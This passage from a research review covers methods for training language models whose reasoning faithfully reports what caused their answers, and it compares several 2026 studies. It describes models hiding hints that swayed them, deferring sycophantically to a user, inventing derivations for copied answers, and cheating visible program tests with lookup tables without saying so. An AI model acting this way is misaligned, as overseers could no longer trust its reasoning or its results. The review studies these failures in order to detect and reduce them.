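On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The score therefore rose from about 0.34 to 0.92. Across four question sets, it rose by 0.31 to 0.48.

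In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and treated the matter as minor in its reasoning. After training, it gave the same answer, but it first reasoned that eating the donut was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model is rewarded for disclosing that it deferred, whereas the remedy Ferreira and colleagues tried mainly discouraged the model from using the cue.

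The gains carried over well to new cues of the same general kind. On general-knowledge questions, the score for cues absent from training was 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning without rewriting. A smaller model trained on those questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions.

Training worked less well on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. It raised the score of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model learned the training examples perfectly, so it had memorised what to say about them without learning when to say it.

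Hase and Potts also replaced cues with more general changes to the question, such as changing "most" to "least". In this version, the simulator has to use the reasoning on one question to predict the answer to a related one. Accuracy rose by only about two points, and in two of the four question sets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from more informative reasoning. Accuracy didn't improve on general-knowledge questions. Skill at one version of the test didn't carry over to the other.

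Another experiment, in which the cue appeared only in the second question, helps explain the difference. The policy had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and its guesses were of little use to the simulator. A policy can learn to report the effect of something conspicuous in the prompt, but it can't list everything that might have changed its answer. The large gains therefore apply to a fairly narrow form of faithfulness, but that form matters for detecting flattery and leaked answers.

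### Reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, start from the idea that if a model's reasoning really leads to its answer, other capable models should be able to continue it from partway through and reach the same answer. Their method, REMUL, cuts each reasoning text after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models continue from each cut, and the reward is the number of the nine continuations that end in the policy's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

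The listeners also see the question, so their agreement with the policy may not depend on its reasoning. If 150 is pencilled beside the timetable, for example, a listener might copy the number too. A policy could also earn the reward by stating its answer in the first few lines.

The evaluation included three tests that the reward didn't use. One adds a user's suggested answer to the question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the reasoning cites the suggestion. Another cuts the reasoning short and forces an answer, and the third inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. Higher scores on the last two mean that right answers depend more on having the full, undamaged reasoning. These are the averages over four benchmarks for Qwen3-14B:

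| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Cut short | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Answer reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Sum of the two rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The listener reward improved all three outside measures but lowered accuracy. REMUL restores accuracy with a separate stage of supervised training, in which the loss covers only the final answers. The model keeps more than half of the improvement on each measure.

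The last row shows a risk of rewards based on hints. Training the model directly to cite hints made it much better at citing them, but it scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on both tests of whether it used its reasoning. The models trained by Cheah and colleagues and by Hase and Potts may have improved in a similarly narrow way, since their strongest results also come from inserted cues.

The tests that cut or damage the reasoning are based on accuracy, so a model that gets worse can appear to depend more on its reasoning. This could explain some of the gain from the listener reward alone. It is less likely to explain REMUL's gain, because REMUL's accuracy also rose. The higher score on the test that cuts reasoning short is also evidence that the policy didn't usually reveal its answer early.

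The gains are modest, however. REMUL raised the rate of citing hints by 2.6 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or about three questions out of at most 120, and by 2.8 points on the largest benchmark, which has 3,259 questions. Training on logic problems from the same source as one of the benchmarks raised accuracy on that benchmark from 75.3% to 83.0%, but lowered the rate of citing hints from 63.0% to 61.3%. REMUL's effect on faithfulness evidently depends on the training questions as well as the reward.

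### Why the two rewards conflicted

Adding the listener reward to an answer reward did little to improve either accuracy or faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that the answer part of the combined reward stagnated during training, while the listener part rose more slowly than when it was used alone. They conclude that the two signals conflict.

The weights may partly explain the conflict. The paper describes the two rewards as equal, but by its formula a right answer is worth 3 points and full agreement among the listeners is worth 9. This corresponds to $k = 3$ in the plain sum, well above the limit of 1 that keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach earns 9 points, more than the 8 earned by a right answer that only five reach. A run with a right answer worth more than 9 points would show whether the conflict persists when right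 answers always rank first.

The listener reward would probably still conflict with correctness in some cases, because it favours reasoning that is easy to follow from the start. Such reasoning isn't always the most likely to solve the problem. On a hard question, the policy may find the right answer through a late insight that no listener could anticipate from the first quarter of the reasoning. A wrong answer that is easier to anticipate would then earn more agreement from the listener.

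### A bonus for needing the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried to reward dependence on the reasoning more directly. Their policy, based on Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice only about 13% of the time. The reward was

$$r = y\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and $d$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. This works like a gate on right answers, with a test of dependence in place of a reasoning score.

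The bonus did not measurably improve decision quality or faithfulness. Mendi and Bent think this is because cutting the reasoning removes content and also disrupts the format in which the model works. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Damaged reasoning pushes the model back towards that behavior.

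They separated the two effects by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, while filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is the effect of keeping half of the real content, so the content matters. But the bonus doesn't depend on this difference, so a policy could earn it by needing some text between the reasoning tags, regardless of its content.

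The bonus probably favoured silence too. Nearly all the decisions that changed went from silence to speaking, so a correct decision to stay silent could often earn 1.3, while a correct decision to speak would usually earn 1. One version of the policy trained with the bonus missed 47.4% of its chances to speak, compared with 39.5% for the policy trained on accuracy alone, though a difference like this could have arisen by chance.

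Mendi and Bent repeated each kind of training three times and measured the effect of the reasoning's content in each run:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The bonus runs average 0.08 and the accuracy runs 0.03, so the bonus may have preserved some dependence on the content. But all six runs fall below the untrained model's 0.126, and the accuracy runs differ by as much as 0.18. Comparing only the second run of each kind would have made the bonus look like a great success, while comparing only the third would have made it look harmful.

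This is also a weak test of what a better bonus could do. In the original set-up, the rewards within about 15 of every 16 groups were identical, so those groups produced no update. More varied sampling reduced the share of such groups to about 3 in 16 without improving the decisions, but a policy that barely changes in training can't show much effect from a change in the reward. The obvious next step is to give the bonus only when real reasoning preserves the decision better than filler does.

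### Reasoning that agrees with its answer

A weaker requirement is that the reasoning not contradict the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, call this faithfulness, but they distinguish it from reporting what caused the answer. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and had a language model check whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the answer.

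This check catches a response that works out 105 minutes and then answers 150, but it misses one that copies the pencilled 150 and invents a calculation to match.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a reward that depended mainly on the answer. Accuracy improved, but consistency generally declined, even on ordinary questions. This fits the earlier experiment, in which answer-only training produced more correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

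They also exposed the model to misleading text during training. For 40% of the questions in two of the data sets, they added a right or wrong caption, or started the reasoning with a right or wrong claim. The model became much better at ignoring wrong captions, but consistency still declined. A reward for correct answers gives full credit to a policy that starts from a false claim, never corrects it and answers correctly from the image. Among the publicly available models they tested, those that best resisted misleading text tended to have the least consistent reasoning.

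The next step was to give credit only when the answer was right and the reasoning supported it. This preserved consistency, but when Zhao and colleagues combined it with the added captions and claims, the policy learned the shortcut of following the added text. Whenever that text was right, repeating it produced a right answer with consistent reasoning.

The combined reward strengthens the incentive to take this shortcut. When a response begins with a false claim, the policy now has to detect the mistake, correct it in writing and then reach the right answer, whereas it only has to agree with a true claim. A policy that can't yet distinguish true claims from false ones will earn most of its reward when the claim is true, and GRPO will reinforce whatever it did in those cases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method needs a base model that can already make this distinction. Their repeated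 runs also differed widely, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data, so the exact course of the collapse may not be reproducible.

### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid rewarding the reasoning at all. Their policies earn a reward only for a right answer or for passing tests, and the change is in how GRPO turns that reward into an update. When a language model writes its answer, it draws on both the prompt and the reasoning. Training can therefore strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. They tried four ways to discourage this:

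- preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when computing the update
- leaving that computation unchanged but blocking the part of the update that would strengthen the direct route
- letting only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters
- disturbing the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update

They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to follow the guess and its accuracy settled near 75%, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four changes made the number appear in the reasoning much more often. Updating only through the reasoning tokens also made answers noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

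Counting appearances of the number can overstate disclosure, because a false derivation that ends in the guessed number also contains it. A better test altered the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which alteration changed the answer more. With ordinary training, altering the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With the first three changes, altering the reasoning had about as much effect as altering the prompt, or more.

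In a second task, the models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to pass nearly all of these, often by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Under ordinary training, the models almost never disclosed this trick in their reasoning. Three of the four changes made the trick much more visible there, but none stopped the cheating. Blocking only the backward part of the direct route had little effect on disclosure, although it had helped in arithmetic.

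In the most relevant test of generalisation, Jia, Benton and Easley trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints afterwards. Updating the model only through its reasoning tokens didn't change its accuracy without hints or make it less likely to follow a hint. But when it followed one, its reasoning continued to reveal this, whereas under ordinary training the model disclosed hints less often. The model can't have learned a stock phrase for admitting to hints, because it saw none in training.

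Even so, routing information through the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Suppose the policy reads the pencilled 150, writes "2 hours 30 minutes is 150 minutes" because it already has the number, and then copies 150 from its reasoning into the answer. The answer depends entirely on the reasoning, so changing the number there would change the answer, but the text doesn't show that the number was copied from the pencilled 150. The method doesn't make this kind of deception harder, though it may be less common when nothing rewards a tidy derivation.

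Measures of faithfulness also need checking. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two existing models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. One of the paper's proposed measures of how much a model depends on its reasoning ranked the two in the wrong order. The paper relies mainly on other measures that gave the expected order, but one pair of models is little evidence for choosing between measures.

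### Support from a source is different evidence

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) study whether each reasoning step follows from a supplied text. They call this context faithfulness, another name for grounding, and distinguish it from process faithfulness, or faithfulness in the stricter sense. A step fails if it invents a fact, contradicts the text, attaches a fact to the wrong person or draws a conclusion the text doesn't support.

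Their benchmark contains reasoning from ten models on questions about documents and logical arguments. Three language models labelled the training examples, and people labelled a test set of 437 reasoning texts with 2,044 steps. Among the test texts with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose cases where the language models had disagreed, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary questions.

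Adding a signal for supported steps to reinforcement learning reportedly improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. This result is useful for anyone who wants a model to answer from documents.

Grounding and causal faithfulness need different tests, so showing that a response is grounded in its source isn't evidence that its reasoning reports what caused the answer. A judge can assess grounding from a single response by comparing its statements with the source. To assess causal faithfulness, someone has to change the input or the reasoning, run the model again and see whether the answer changes as the original reasoning implies.

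Changing the arrival time in the train question to 17:00, but leaving the pencil mark in place, would reveal whether the model had copied 150, because calculating the answer would now give 180. A reward for grounding would never produce that comparison.

Grounding rewards can still make reasoning more faithful indirectly, because a policy that has to cite the relevant passage at every step may come to rely on those passages. To test this, one could alter a cited fact and then an uncited fact of the same kind, and check whether only the first change affects the answer.

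### The results side by side

The last column gives the results that say most about whether a policy learned more than the rewarded test.

| Study | Property measured | Reward | Result | Test outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheah and colleagues | Explanation names an insertion that changed the decision | 1 if mention matches influence | Correlation for neutral words rose from near 0 to 0.54 and 0.40 | Held on new question sets, with little transfer to other kinds of insertion |
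| Hase and Potts | Reasoning reveals what the answer would be without a cue | Correct prediction by a simulator | Score rose by 31 to 48 points | Held for new cues in favour of an option, but not for cues against one |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Other models can finish the reasoning with the same answer | Number of matching continuations, followed by supervised training on answers | Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on Qwen3-14B | Citing hints rose by 2.5 points, and answers depended more on intact reasoning |
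| Mendi and Bent | Decision depends on the reasoning | Bonus if cutting the reasoning changes a right decision | No measurable gain | No gain over the untrained model when compared with neutral filler |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning agrees with the answer | Credit only for right answers with consistent reasoning | Consistency preserved, but training with added text collapsed onto a shortcut | Little gain in resistance to misleading text |
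| Jia, Benton and Easley | Answer depends on the prompt through the reasoning | Answer or test reward only, with a changed update | Shortcuts became more visible, but cheating on tests continued | Disclosure held for wrong hints absent from training |
| Pham and colleagues | Steps have support in a source text | Signal for supported steps added to task training | Reported gains in accuracy and reliability | Grounding doesn't establish what caused the answer |
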